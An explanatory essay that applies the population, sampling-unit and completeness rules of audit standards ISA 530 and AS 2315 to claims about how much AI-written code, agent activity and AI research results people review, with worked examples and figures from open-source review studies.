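# Population and sampling unit in audit standards, applied to human review of AI output

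## What audit sampling is and what the two standards say

Audit sampling means testing some of the items in a set of records to reach a conclusion about the whole set. Financial auditors have relied on it since the early twentieth century, when companies grew too large for anyone to check every transaction, and their professional bodies have since written detailed rules for it. Much of that rule-making is about defining what a percentage is a percentage of, which is necessary for the percentage to mean anything and has little to do with money.

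Suppose an organization uses AI to write software and announces that people review 90% of its AI-written code. The meaning of that figure depends on which code the organization includes, which list it counts from, and what unit it counts. It might include all the code that its AI systems wrote last year, or only the code that reached customers. If it counts from a log that misses the changes engineers pasted in by hand, the figure is a percentage of the logged changes only. Much software work passes through pull requests, which are sets of code changes that someone proposes for approval before they join a codebase. One pull request may contain three lines and another three thousand, so an organization can review 90% of its pull requests and leave most of its AI-written lines unread.

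Auditors and statisticians have terms for these questions. The population is the entire set of items about which someone wants a conclusion. The sampling frame is the list or record from which the items come, and it may omit part of the population. Completeness means that the frame omits nothing in the population. A sampling unit is an individual item in the population, such as a pull request or a line of code. The 90% is a figure for review coverage, which is the share of AI-produced work, counted in a stated unit, that people have reviewed.

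### Who issues the standards

Most countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national bodies issue in their own editions. ISA 530 covers sampling. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), and the New Zealand edition, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), contain the same definitions and requirements under the same paragraph numbers. In the United States, auditors of public companies follow the sampling rules in *AS 2315*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

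The American standard has the longer history. It descends from SAS 39, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued in 1981. The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide to applying SAS 39, describes how slowly guidance on sampling developed. In the first decades of the twentieth century, auditors sampled with almost no written guidance; a model audit program in the Federal Reserve Bulletin of 1917 included selecting "a few book items" of inventory. In 1955 the institute summarized audit programs that several accountants had drawn up for the same case and found no clear pattern in how much sampling they thought necessary. An AICPA committee did not conclude until 1962 that generally accepted auditing standards permitted statistical sampling.

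The text of AS 2315 is old. Its opening definition of audit sampling is word for word the one that the AICPA guide quotes from SAS 39. Paragraph .47 makes the standard effective for periods ended on or after June 25, 1983, and the text mostly refers to the auditor as "he". Because AS 2315 descends from SAS 39, the 1983 guide is still reasonably useful for reading it, even though the guide predates the PCAOB by about twenty years.

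### Tests, deviations and risks

Auditors use sampling in tests of controls, which check whether people carried out a prescribed procedure, such as an approval, and in tests of details, which check whether recorded amounts are right. The AICPA guide uses an older name for tests of controls, "compliance tests", and describes them as concerned with whether staff performed the necessary procedures, how they performed them, and who did so. A test of controls usually produces a rate of occurrence, while a test of details usually produces a sum of money.

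Human review of AI work looks much more like a control than an account balance, because an organization prescribes it, each item is either reviewed or not, and it is naturally reported as a rate. Tests of controls are therefore the closer model, though the fit is imperfect because the controls that auditors test are meant to keep errors out of the accounts, while code review is meant to keep defects out of software. The counterpart of a test of details would be an inspection of the code itself for correctness, and nobody can infer the result of that inspection from a coverage figure.

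The PCAOB distinguishes deviations from misstatements. A deviation is an item on which nobody carried out the prescribed procedure, or on which nobody can show that they did. Paragraph .35 gives the example of a payment that lacks evidence of the required approval. The payment may still be proper and correctly recorded, so a given rate of deviation will ordinarily lead to a lower rate of misstatement. Similarly, an unreviewed pull request may be flawless. A reviewer may also approve a pull request that has a serious bug, and a test that looks only for approvals will count that item as a success.

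A control is supposed to apply to every transaction in the same way, whatever its size, so the AICPA advises against testing compliance only on high-value items. A team that checks only whether its largest AI-written changes had a reviewer learns little about whether the small ones did.

Before testing a control, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviation he or she would accept. The PCAOB gives examples in paragraph .34. A rate of 5% or less might be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and wants most of the assurance to come from this one sample. A rate of 10% or more might be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely on the control less or will have other tests to draw on.

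If the organization in the announcement about AI-written code requires a person to review every AI-written change, 90% coverage means a deviation rate of 10%. That exceeds the limit in the stricter illustration and is right at the limit in the looser one. If the rule exempts small changes and the unreviewed 10% are all small, the same coverage involves no deviations. A reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell which situation the organization is in.

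Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than testing every item in the same way would. Paragraph 5(c) of the IAASA edition describes two such errors for tests of controls. A sample may make controls look more effective than they are, which is the auditor's main concern because it can lead to a wrong opinion, or less effective than they are, which mostly leads to extra work. The PCAOB calls the first the risk of assessing control risk "too low" and the second the risk of assessing it "too high". For a given sample design, both risks shrink as the sample grows.

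Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling risk, and a larger sample does not reduce it. An auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement because the procedure was unsuitable or because the auditor failed to recognize an error in a transaction. The AICPA adds that no sampling method allows the auditor to measure this risk, although good planning and supervision can make it very small. In paragraph .11, the PCAOB gives the example that asking customers to confirm recorded receivables, the sums they owe, will not reveal unrecorded ones.

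That example also applies to claims about review coverage. An organization may count every pull request in its log instead of drawing a sample, so its sampling risk is zero. But if a third of the AI-written code never entered the log, the 90% figure is still unsupported as a claim about all AI-written code, and recounting the log more carefully will not help. The questions about population, list and unit therefore apply to a full count as much as to a sample.

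Under paragraph .32 of the PCAOB text, sampling does not apply to many controls, chiefly those that leave no documentary evidence of performance. The AICPA guide allows an exception where the auditor plans early enough. For example, an auditor testing the collection of bridge tolls could select days and locations in advance and observe the collection. A programmer who reads an AI-written change, finds it acceptable and records nothing has performed a control that nobody can later test from the files.

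### The two texts side by side

The table sets out where each standard deals with the matters that a coverage claim raises.

| Matter | ISA 530 | AS 2315 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 5(b): the data from which the sample comes and about which the auditor wants conclusions | .16 and .31: the items in the account balance or class of transactions of interest |
| Sampling unit | 5(f): definition; A2: examples | No such term; "items" throughout |
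| Fit between population and purpose | 6: consider the purpose of the procedure and the population's characteristics | .17 (tests of details): determine that the population is appropriate; .31 (tests of controls): consider how the sample relates to the objective |
| Chance of selection | 8: every sampling unit | .24 and .39: all items |
| Completeness | A5, with a reference to ISA 500 | No requirement; the duty is in AS 1105 |
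| Tolerable rate | 5(j) | .34 |
| Item that the auditor cannot test | 11: the auditor "shall treat" it as a deviation | .40: the auditor "should ordinarily" consider it one |
| Sampling and non-sampling risk | 5(c), 5(d), A1 | .10 to .14 |
| Projection of the result | 14, A20 | .26, .41 |

Paragraph 5(b) of the IAASA edition gives the population two roles: it is the data that the auditor samples from, and it is the data that the auditor's conclusions cover. In a sound test, these are the same set. In the case of the 90%, they may well differ, because the count comes from a log and the conclusion is about all AI-written code. The paragraph has no term for this situation, so it helps to have a separate one, the sampling frame, for the list from which the sample is drawn.

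The PCAOB definition avoids the difficulty because it mentions only the items of interest, not where the auditor takes them from. But it identifies those items by an account balance or a class of transactions, and a company's books already divide its business into such classes. No comparable ledger exists for an AI system's work, so someone has to divide it up first.

The PCAOB standard also ties the population to the purpose of the test more firmly than ISA 530 does. Under paragraph 6 of ISA 530, the auditor "shall consider" the purpose of the procedure and the characteristics of the population. The explanatory text in A5 adds that considering the evidence sought will help the auditor define what counts as a deviation and decide which population to use. Under paragraph .17 of the PCAOB standard, the auditor "should determine" that the population is appropriate for the specific audit objective,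 and PCAOB standards ordinarily use "should" to state a duty. For example, sampling recorded items will never uncover omitted ones.

However, paragraph .17 is in the part of AS 2315 on tests of details. The part on tests of controls begins at .31 with a list of considerations, including the relationship of the sample to the objective of the test and the characteristics of the population, but it has no sentence equivalent to the one in .17. Anyone who treats human review as a control and cites .17 is therefore arguing by analogy and should say so. The analogy seems reasonable, since the logic is the same in both kinds of test. The AICPA guide also places the same duty in its chapter on compliance tests, on the ground that an auditor can project sample results only to the population from which the sample came.

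The two standards nearly agree on selection. Paragraph 8 of ISA 530 requires that every sampling unit have a chance of selection. Paragraphs .24 and .39 of AS 2315 refer to "all items in the population" rather than sampling units, and .39 adds that the method should ideally be able to select items from the entire period under audit. An item missing from the list has no chance of selection, so an auditor who works from an incomplete list fails to meet these provisions, regardless of any explicit requirement for completeness.

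None of these paragraphs explicitly directs the auditor to check that the list is complete. In ISA 530, that instruction appears in the application material, the explanatory text that follows the requirements. The requirements themselves are paragraphs 6 to 15. In the edition from the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, each of these imposes its duties with the word "shall", and none mentions completeness. Under paragraph A5 of the application material in the IAASA edition, the auditor performs procedures to obtain evidence that the population is complete, as part of fulfilling paragraph 10 of ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence.

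AS 2315 contains even less, and never uses the terms "completeness" or "sampling unit". A note to paragraph .06 refers the reader to AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, for the appropriateness of evidence in general. AS 1105 requires auditors who use information produced by the company, such as a printed list of transactions, to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. In practice, auditors often test such a list by reconciling it with another record.

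The standards also give little guidance on the sampling unit. ISA 530 defines it in 5(f) as "the individual items constituting a population", and A2 gives examples ranging from sales invoices to single monetary units. The requirement in paragraph 8 presupposes that the auditor has a unit in mind, but no requirement directs the auditor to choose one or specifies the grounds for choosing. AS 2315 refers only to "items", which could mean whole invoices or single lines on them.

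### What the AICPA guide adds

The missing instructions are in the AICPA guide. Its chapter on compliance tests lays out the work in eight steps:

1. Settle the objectives of the test.
2. Define what counts as a deviation.
3. Define the population. This includes defining the period that the test covers, defining the sampling unit, and considering whether the population is complete.
4. Choose a method of selection, such as random numbers or every two-hundredth item.
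5. Determine the sample size in light of the tolerable rate, the deviation rate that the auditor expects, and the risk of relying too much on the control.
6. Examine the selected items.
7. Evaluate the results by calculating the deviation rate, allowing for sampling risk, and looking at the nature of the deviations as well as their number.
8. Document the procedure.

The steps are deliberately ordered so that the auditor decides what the test is for, and what would count as a failure, before choosing which items to examine. An organization roughly reverses this order if it starts with whatever log it keeps, computes the share of entries that carry an approval, and then words a claim to fit the result.

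Under the third step, the guide treats the sampling unit as part of the definition of the population. This makes sense, since no one can list the members of a set without knowing what one member is. The guide advises defining the unit in light of the control being tested; it may be a document, an entry or a line item. The guide also distinguishes the population from the "physical representation of the population", such as a printout, from which auditors select items. Paragraph 5(b) of ISA 530 does not make this distinction. The physical representation is what statisticians call the sampling frame, and any conclusion auditors reach relates only to it.

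The guide presents the recommendations of an AICPA subcommittee, and according to its opening notice, members may have to justify departing from them. This gives the guide more authority than ordinary advice, but it is not a standard or a PCAOB rule.

Good audit practice can fairly be summarized as defining the population, confirming that it is complete, and fixing the sampling unit. Neither ISA 530 nor AS 2315 contains this as a single rule, and the steps come from several documents. The duty to find an appropriate population is clearest in AS 2315, in the part on tests of details. The duty to obtain evidence of completeness comes from the standards on audit evidence, ISA 500 and AS 1105, and the application material of ISA 530 refers to it. The instruction to define the sampling unit comes from the AICPA guide. An AI developer that claimed to follow "the audit standard" on these points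 would need to say which of these texts it meant.

### Where the texts stand in December 2026

Both standards are close to documents in motion, though the paragraphs that matter here are fairly still.

In the United States, an amendment to paragraph .11 of AS 2315 takes effect on December 15, 2026. It is part of a package built around QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the package in September 2024. It was to take effect on December 15, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), but the PCAOB postponed it by a year. The PCAOB revised QC 1000 again in September 2026 without changing the new date. The SEC approved those revisions on November 2, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. A week later, Prickett (2026) confirmed in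 *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* that the December date still held.

The effect on sampling looks small. Paragraph .11, on non-sampling risk, ends with a reference to AS 1110, a quality control standard that the PCAOB rescinds on the same day. The PCAOB has to remove at least that reference. It lists no amendment to any other paragraph of AS 2315, so the provisions on population and selection do not change.

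ISA 530 has been just as stable. The table of amendments in the XRB's June 2021 compilation shows a change to only one paragraph since 2011, A7, which covers the auditor's expected rate of deviation. A New Zealand instrument from the XRB (2026) repeats the definitions of population and sampling risk word for word. The current British edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), dates from September.

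The larger change is coming in ISA 500, which ISA 530 relies on for completeness. According to the IAASB's project page, *Audit Evidence and Risk Response*, the work began in March 2019 as a project on audit evidence alone. On August 5, 2026, the IAASB (2026) released draft revisions of ISA 500 and two related standards, ISA 330 on responses to risk and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. It is taking comments until December 15. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for final standards. The proposals would apply to periods beginning about eighteen months after approval, so on that schedule auditors would not have to follow them before mid-2029.

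The drafts would keep the completeness duty and strengthen the requirements around it. The AUASB's consultation paper *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarizes the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which they now need only consider. Paragraph 12 of the draft keeps the existing focus on accuracy and completeness for information that the audited entity produces. A new paragraph 13 would require evidence that information is reliable, which the auditor could get by testing the controls over it or by other procedures. An auditor who samples from a client's list would then need evidence that the list is reliable. The paper's list of consequential amendments includes several other standards but not ISA 530, although the cross-reference in A5 may need updating once ISA 500 is renumbered.

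## Defining the population a claim is about

An auditor who examines what a company owes its suppliers asks whether the recorded debts are real and whether any debts are missing from the books. Both questions concern the same account, but each needs its own population.

To check that recorded debts are real, the auditor picks entries from the list of payables and looks for the invoice behind each one. Sampling that list can't reveal missing debts, because an invoice that nobody entered isn't on it. In paragraph .17 of AS 2315, the PCAOB suggests sampling cash payments made after year-end instead. Suppose the company's year ends on December 31 and it pays a supplier $40,000 on January 20. The auditor finds the bill, sees that the goods arrived on December 12, and checks whether the year-end payables include the $40,000. If they don't, the company had an unrecorded debt. To find unrecorded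 sales, the PCAOB suggests sampling shipping documents and looking for the matching sales, because a shipping document still exists when a company ships goods but forgets to record the sale.

Auditors call this the direction of testing. SAICA (2017), the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants, notes that ISA 500's application material gives the same payables example with a longer list of places to look: later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, and records of goods received that match no invoice. The extra sources matter because a bill still unpaid at the time of the test won't appear among the later payments. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* to the Australian edition of ISA 330 makes the general point that auditors may test whether items exist by starting from the items in the reported figure, and whether any are missing by starting from the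 items that ought to be in it.

Auditors still break this simple rule. ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, lists among the faults in audit work checking recorded trade creditors against invoices instead of looking for what the client hasn't recorded. SAICA describes a related fault that regulators have found, in which audit files contain no evidence that the system-generated list used to test for understatement was suitable.

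The same mistake is easy to make with human review. A company that keeps a log of completed code reviews can sample the log to check whether those reviews took place. If it samples the same log to find out whether people review all of its AI-written code, the answer will always be 100%, because the log contains only reviewed changes. That test has to sample from all the AI-written code and check whether each sampled change was reviewed.

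### The period

A population also has dates, so AS 2315 treats selecting from the entire period under audit as the ideal. The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, on responding to risks of misstatement, is stricter. An auditor who relies on a control must have evidence that it worked during the entire "period of reliance", the part of the year for which the auditor plans to rely on it. An auditor who has tested a control only up to September should work out what further evidence to obtain for the remaining months. If the company has significantly changed the control since then, the auditor should obtain evidence about the new version. These rules are in paragraphs .16 and .28 to .30, but paragraph .39 of AS 2315 refers instead to paragraphs .44 to .46 of AS 2301, which cover tests of the recorded amounts.

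The AUASB text adds that when a company used substantially different controls at different times, the auditor considers each one separately. This matters for review of AI work because that review changes quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated reviewer running on Claude, the company's AI model, now reads proposed changes to the codebase before they merge. If people review less, or differently, after such a tool is introduced, the periods before and after have different controls, and a single figure for the year would combine them.

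### Three claims that sound alike

"People review our AI's work" could mean at least three things:

- **The production claim:** people review AI-written code that reaches production, meaning the live systems that customers use.
- **The agent claim:** people review what AI agents do inside the company.
- **The research claim:** people review the AI-produced research results on which decisions rest.

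Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a month. Of these, 2,000 end in a code change that goes live, and engineers review 1,800 of the changes. The company can truthfully report 90% for the production claim. If nobody looks at the other 8,000 runs, people have seen the output of only 18% of all runs, and reading a finished change is not the same as checking how the agent made it. In the same month, managers base decisions on 40 AI-produced research results, and researchers check 10 of them, which gives 25% for the research claim.

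The figures that companies publish come closest to the production claim but don't quite match it. *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (Jacobs) reports Google's statement that AI generates about three-quarters of its new code and that engineers then review it. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. New code and merged code both include code that may never reach a customer, such as internal tools. The percentages also measure how much of the code AI wrote, not how much of it people reviewed. Google's statement gives no review rate, though taken literally it implies 100%.

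For the agent claim, the population is the agents' runs. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages and the tools the agent used. Finished code is a poor substitute for that record, as an example from Anthropic shows. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little further instruction. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and in about two hours found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Most of that work was done through actions on live systems, which a reviewer of the final fix would not see.

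The population for the agent claim also has to include runs that no person started, since Anthropic says that its agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers to check whether they understand their own AI-assisted work. It quotes a scheme of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. In the scheme's most advanced stage, Claude starts most of the agents and people "monitor by exception". This presumably means that people look only at runs that seem unusual, but the runs they don't look at still belong to the population.

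For the research claim, the auditor has to start by listing the decisions the company made in the period, including decisions to abandon a line of work, and then trace each one back to the results behind it. A folder of reviewed research reports leaves out results that nobody reviewed, just as a list of recorded payables leaves out unrecorded ones. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, against about 23% for two human researchers, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If a company changed its training methods because of such a result, the result would belong to the population for the research claim even if none of the project's code ever reached a customer.

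### What belongs in each population

No auditing standard has rules for sorting AI work, so an organization has to write its own. ISA 530 contains a useful principle for this. Under paragraph A6 of the IAASA edition, the auditor should count all the conditions relevant to the purpose of a test, and only those. For example, posting a payment to the wrong customer's account is a real error, but it leaves total receivables unchanged, so it may not count as a misstatement in a test of that total. Paragraph A6 is about what counts as an error, but an organization can use the same principle to decide what belongs in a population. The table applies it to four kinds of work that are hard to place.

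| | Production claim | Agent claim | Research claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Changes with AI-written code that went live in the period | All agent runs on company systems in the period | AI-produced results behind a decision made in the period |
| Discarded drafts | Out | In | Out, but abandoned runs on the same question count as part of the result |
| Experiments | Out, unless they involved customers or their code later went live | In | In if a decision relied on them |
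| Mixed human and AI work | In if AI wrote any of the change | In if an agent acted at all | In if AI designed, ran or analyzed any of the work |
| Work that another AI approved | In | In | In |

Discarded drafts are irrelevant to the production claim because no customer uses them. They matter for the agent claim because an agent may delete the wrong files while writing a draft, and discarding the draft does not restore those files.

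The population is harder to define for a research claim. Bodkin and colleagues include a fictional case in which an engineer runs a set of benchmark tests twice. The first run shows a six-point swing on one benchmark, and the engineer reports only the second. When an auditor asks what justified leaving out the first run, the engineer has no answer. Someone who reviewed only the second run would have missed evidence about whether the reported result is right. It therefore seems best to treat the reported result as the item and to require its reviewer to see the abandoned runs too.

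A company needs a threshold for deciding which changes count as AI-written when AI and an engineer both contributed. If it counts a change only when AI wrote all of it, an engineer can take the change out of the population by editing one line. Counting every change that contains any AI-written code avoids this, but includes changes in which AI only completed a line or two. The company could choose a threshold in between, but would then have to measure how much of each change AI wrote.

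A company has most reason to leave work that another AI approved out of the population, since doing so raises the human review rate. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where AI agents both contribute the code and review it. They note that people may also have reviewed those pull requests, because their data cover only reviews by AI. Approval by an AI therefore does not show whether a person reviewed an item, and it is no reason to remove the item from the population.

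Counting only reviewed work can change a result substantially. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular code repositories. It reports that 12,975 of them had some recorded review, and that people took part in 5,350 of those. People were involved in 41% of the reviewed pull requests, but in only 16% of all the pull requests. The 16% figure is the relevant one for a claim about AI-written work as a whole, though it may be too low because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

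A legitimate exclusion can also change the review rate. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looks at projects that merge some pull requests without review. Among agents' pull requests, 69% of those for tests had no review, compared with 41% of those that reorganized existing code and 25% of bug fixes. Test code checks a product and is mostly not part of what customers run, so a claim about production code can exclude much of it. A company that stopped counting test code would probably see its review coverage rise, even if it reviewed no more code than before.

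### What the open-source figures show

Bodkin and colleagues have published some of the most detailed figures on human review in AI development. They studied 224 organizations with public code on GitHub, taking every public repository from 179 AI developers but only repositories on AI topics from 45 larger organizations, such as Google and Microsoft. This gave them 2,135 repositories and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. They covered October 2025 to June 2026 and used the first quarter of 2024, which predates the coding agents they could detect, as a baseline.

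They count a merged pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than its author submitted a review within eight weeks of its creation. Reviews from bot accounts don't count. Pull requests that authors merged themselves stay in the denominator, which is sensible because those are the ones that might have escaped review.

They then divide the pull requests into three groups. The first contains all pull requests from "fleet operators", the 42 accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one of the quarters studied. They split the rest by whether they found traces of AI use. In the group without traces, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests throughout. The rate for the group with traces was lower in every month, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, with monthly gaps ranging from 1.4 to 17.9 points. The rate for fleet operators fell below 30%.

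**The fleet rate depends heavily on which repositories are in the population.** Bodkin and colleagues also calculated rates for a constant panel of 332 repositories that had at least five pull requests in every quarter studied. The quarterly rates below are calculated from their monthly figures.

| Quarter | Fleet review rate, all repositories | Fleet review rate, constant panel |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 40% | 40% |
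| Q1 2026 | 27% | 34% |
| Q2 2026 | 22% | 46% |

At the end of 2025, people reviewed fleet pull requests at the same rate in the panel as across all repositories. Six months later, the panel's rate was more than double the overall rate. About three-quarters of the fleet pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 came from repositories outside the panel, where people reviewed only about 14% of them. The collapse in fleet review therefore took place in repositories that were new or had too little activity in some quarter to qualify for the panel. The panel is suitable for studying how established projects treat high-volume accounts, but it leaves out most of the pull requests needed to measure how much fleet work people review.

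Excluding the fleet accounts also raises the share of all merged pull requests that people reviewed in the second quarter of 2026, from 69% to 77%. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and did not determine how much of their work AI wrote, so it is unclear how much of it to count as AI-written code. The review rate for AI pull requests in that quarter is 70% if all fleet work is left out, and would be 47% if AI wrote all the fleet work.

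**The gap between AI and non-AI pull requests depends on weighting.** The 8.1-point gap comes from pooled figures, in which every pull request counts equally. Bodkin and colleagues also averaged the review rates of individual repositories, giving more weight to those with more core contributors. Suppose people review 60% of the 900 AI pull requests in a repository with 10 core contributors, and 90% of the 100 AI pull requests in a repository with 30. The pooled rate is 63%, because most of the pull requests are in the first repository. Weighting by core contributors raises the rate to 82.5%, since the second repository then counts three times as much as the first.

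In the actual data for June 2026, the pooled rates were 71.2% for AI pull requests and 78.8% for the others. The weighted rates were 78.1% and 78.2%. Changing the population affects this gap much less than weighting does. In the constant panel, the monthly figures give a median gap of about 7 points, although the figure in the paper's text is 8.

The weighted figures are compatible with the view that reviewers treat AI work like any other and that the gap only reflects where the AI work is, but they don't establish it. They average over different sets of repositories, 459 for AI pull requests and 730 for the others, and the margins of error are about four points either way. In any case, a claim about review coverage is about the work, so the relevant rate is the pooled one, which counts an unreviewed change the same even in a repository with few contributors.

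Weighting also affects the fleet figures. In June 2026, the contributor-weighted fleet rate across all repositories was 44%, and the pooled rate was 20%.

The population also depends on the period a claim covers. The number of merged pull requests with traces of AI rose from 863 in October 2025 to 9,697 in June 2026. April through June accounted for more than 60% of the nine-month total, so a rate pooled over all nine months would mostly describe those three.

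### Who counts as an AI author

By the second quarter of 2026, Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests, a figure they call a floor. They identified it from signs such as a line in the change history that credits an AI tool, an account that belongs to a coding agent, or a branch name typical of such tools. These methods miss AI suggestions that a programmer accepts while typing, and tools that leave no trace by default. Some projects also combine a series of changes into one when merging, which can erase the evidence.

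The "non-AI" group therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. If people review untraced AI work at about the same rate as traced AI work, the true gap between AI and human work is wider than 8.1 points, because the comparison group includes some of the less-reviewed AI work.

The 17% is also a minimum only for the organizations in the study, not for open-source AI development in general. Bodkin and colleagues excluded organizations where fewer than five pull requests, and less than 0.1% of the total, showed signs of AI-written code, because those organizations' tools or policies might hide it. Excluding them makes sense for a study of how people review visible AI work.

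Another result covers a smaller population, the pull requests that people reviewed. Reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on pull requests without traces of AI and 1.4 on those with them. Fleet accounts are again counted separately. Because the calculation excludes unreviewed pull requests, the decline is in addition to any gap in coverage. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the decline as suggesting that reviewers are paying less attention.

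### What the study cannot show about private laboratories

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that open-source work differs from research inside the leading AI companies, including in the incentives to hide AI contributions. The mix of work is probably also very different. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of its merged code to Claude, while the study could trace AI in 17% of pull requests. Even if many more pull requests contained AI work that the study couldn't trace, a review rate from one setting isn't a valid estimate for the other.

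The figures also bear on only one of the three claims, and only approximately, because a merged pull request may never reach production. The data contain no agent runs, so they cannot support or refute a claim about what agents do inside a company, and they do not link research results to decisions.

For work inside the companies, Bodkin and colleagues suggest measures based on transcripts of people's sessions with AI agents, such as how often and how long people inspect the agents' output. Most of these measures require internal data, and nobody has piloted them yet.

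## Checking that the population is complete

After an organization has defined its population, it needs a list of the items in it. This list, called the sampling frame, may omit some items, and no test that selects items from the list can cover the missing ones.

Suppose a software team's log lists 6,000 AI-written changes, and people reviewed 5,400 of them, or 90%. A random sample of 100 logged changes would usually give an estimate within about six percentage points of that rate, and checking all 6,000 would give the exact rate. But if another 3,000 changes never entered the log, the true review rate could be anywhere from 60% (5,400 of 9,000), if people reviewed none of them, to 93%, if people reviewed them all. A larger sample from the log can't narrow that range, because it would include none of the missing changes.

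In general, let *c* be the share of the population that the frame contains, *f* the review rate inside the frame, and *u* the review rate outside it. The true review rate is *c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × *u*. Sampling from the frame improves only the estimate of *f*. Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 1, the true rate lies in a range of width 1 − *c*, the missing share. A team that wants to narrow its review rate to a five-point range has to know that its list omits no more than 5% of the work.

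The true figure is probably in the lower half of the range, because whatever kept a change out of the log may also have kept it away from a reviewer.

Sampling can reveal items that don't belong on the list, so they are less of a problem than omitted items, which can't be selected. For example, paragraph A14 of ISA 530, in the edition from IAASA, covers an auditor who is testing payment authorization and selects a voided check. If the check was properly voided, the auditor examines another item instead.

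### What the standards require of a company's own list

ISA 530's discussion of completeness refers to paragraph 10 of ISA 500, which is slightly surprising because that paragraph is about selection. It requires the auditor to choose a way of picking items that will serve the purpose of the test. Paragraph 9 covers information produced by the audited company, and requires the auditor to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose. This includes, where necessary, getting evidence that the information is accurate and complete.

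If an incomplete list is a defect in how the auditor selects items, as the choice of paragraph implies, it is a defect no matter who compiled the list. An auditor who gets the list from a software vendor instead of the company still has to check whether anything is missing.

The explanatory text of ISA 500 also gives the example of an auditor who tests whether payments were authorized. The results are less reliable if the list of payments is incomplete. The same applies to a claim about review coverage, with AI-written changes in place of payments and human review in place of authorization.

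Paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's AS 1105 sets a firmer duty to test company-produced information, with no qualification about circumstances. The auditor should also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough. This second duty matters for AI work because a list of every change released in March could be complete but useless for a claim about AI-written code if it doesn't show which changes AI wrote.

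Some auditors skip this work. For example, SAICA describes audit files with no evidence that a system-generated list was suitable. PCAOB staff raised a similar concern in a 2013 practice alert on audits of internal control, after inspections found that firms had relied on system-generated reports without testing them adequately.

### How auditors test a list

The quickest check is to compare the list with a total from another source. An auditor who receives a list of customer invoices compares their sum with sales in the general ledger, the company's master record of its accounts. A software team could compare the number of changes in its review log with the number that its deployment system released. However, a list can match the total and still be incomplete. A list that omits 300 changes and counts 300 others twice will have the right count. And if the log and the deployment system both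 take their entries from the same source, any change missing from that source will be missing from both.

A better check starts from evidence outside the list and traces it back to the list, as auditors do when they search later payments for unrecorded debts. Sampling is useful again here because the auditor samples from a different record. If an auditor picks 60 releases at random from the deployment records and finds all 60 in the review log, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log omits less than 5% of releases. The result covers only work that appears in the deployment records.

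Statisticians use a related method to estimate how many items are missing. Suppose the review log holds 6,000 changes, and engineers separately list 600 AI-written changes from their own notes. If 400 of the 600 are in the log, the log seems to capture two-thirds of the work, which puts the total at about 9,000. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that a change on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The engineers' notes probably omit many of the same minor changes that the log does, in which case the true total is higher than 9,000.

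Auditors also look for gaps in numbering. If a company numbers its shipping documents in advance and the file runs from 4,001 to 4,212 with 4,107 missing, someone has to explain where 4,107 went. This check works only if the company assigns the number before anything can go wrong, and it doesn't detect goods that left without a document. It is also harder to apply to software records. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues (bug reports and requests) in one shared sequence, so gaps among the pull requests are normal. Many systems give agent runs random identifiers, so a missing run leaves no gap in the numbering.

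When a list comes from a database, the auditor can read the query that produced it or run it again, checking for simple errors such as a wrong end date, a missing account, or a filter that excludes entries with a certain status. One error is especially bad for claims about review, because a query that matches pull requests to their reviews may drop every pull request without a review. Every entry in the resulting export will be correct, but the export will show 100% coverage even if some pull requests were never reviewed.

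Finally, the auditor can test the controls over the system itself by checking who can turn logging off, who approves changes to it, and whether it ran all year. The auditor needs to confirm that these controls work, not just that they exist. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an example from the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company had filters to keep a certain set of published transcripts out of its training data, but a configuration error let the transcripts through for several model generations without anyone noticing.

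The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) sensibly proposes occasionally feeding a known bad item into the filter to see whether it gets caught. A team can test a log the same way, by starting an agent run and checking the next day whether the log contains it. Passing this test shows only that logging works for runs started that way, so the team would have to repeat it for each way its people and systems start agents.

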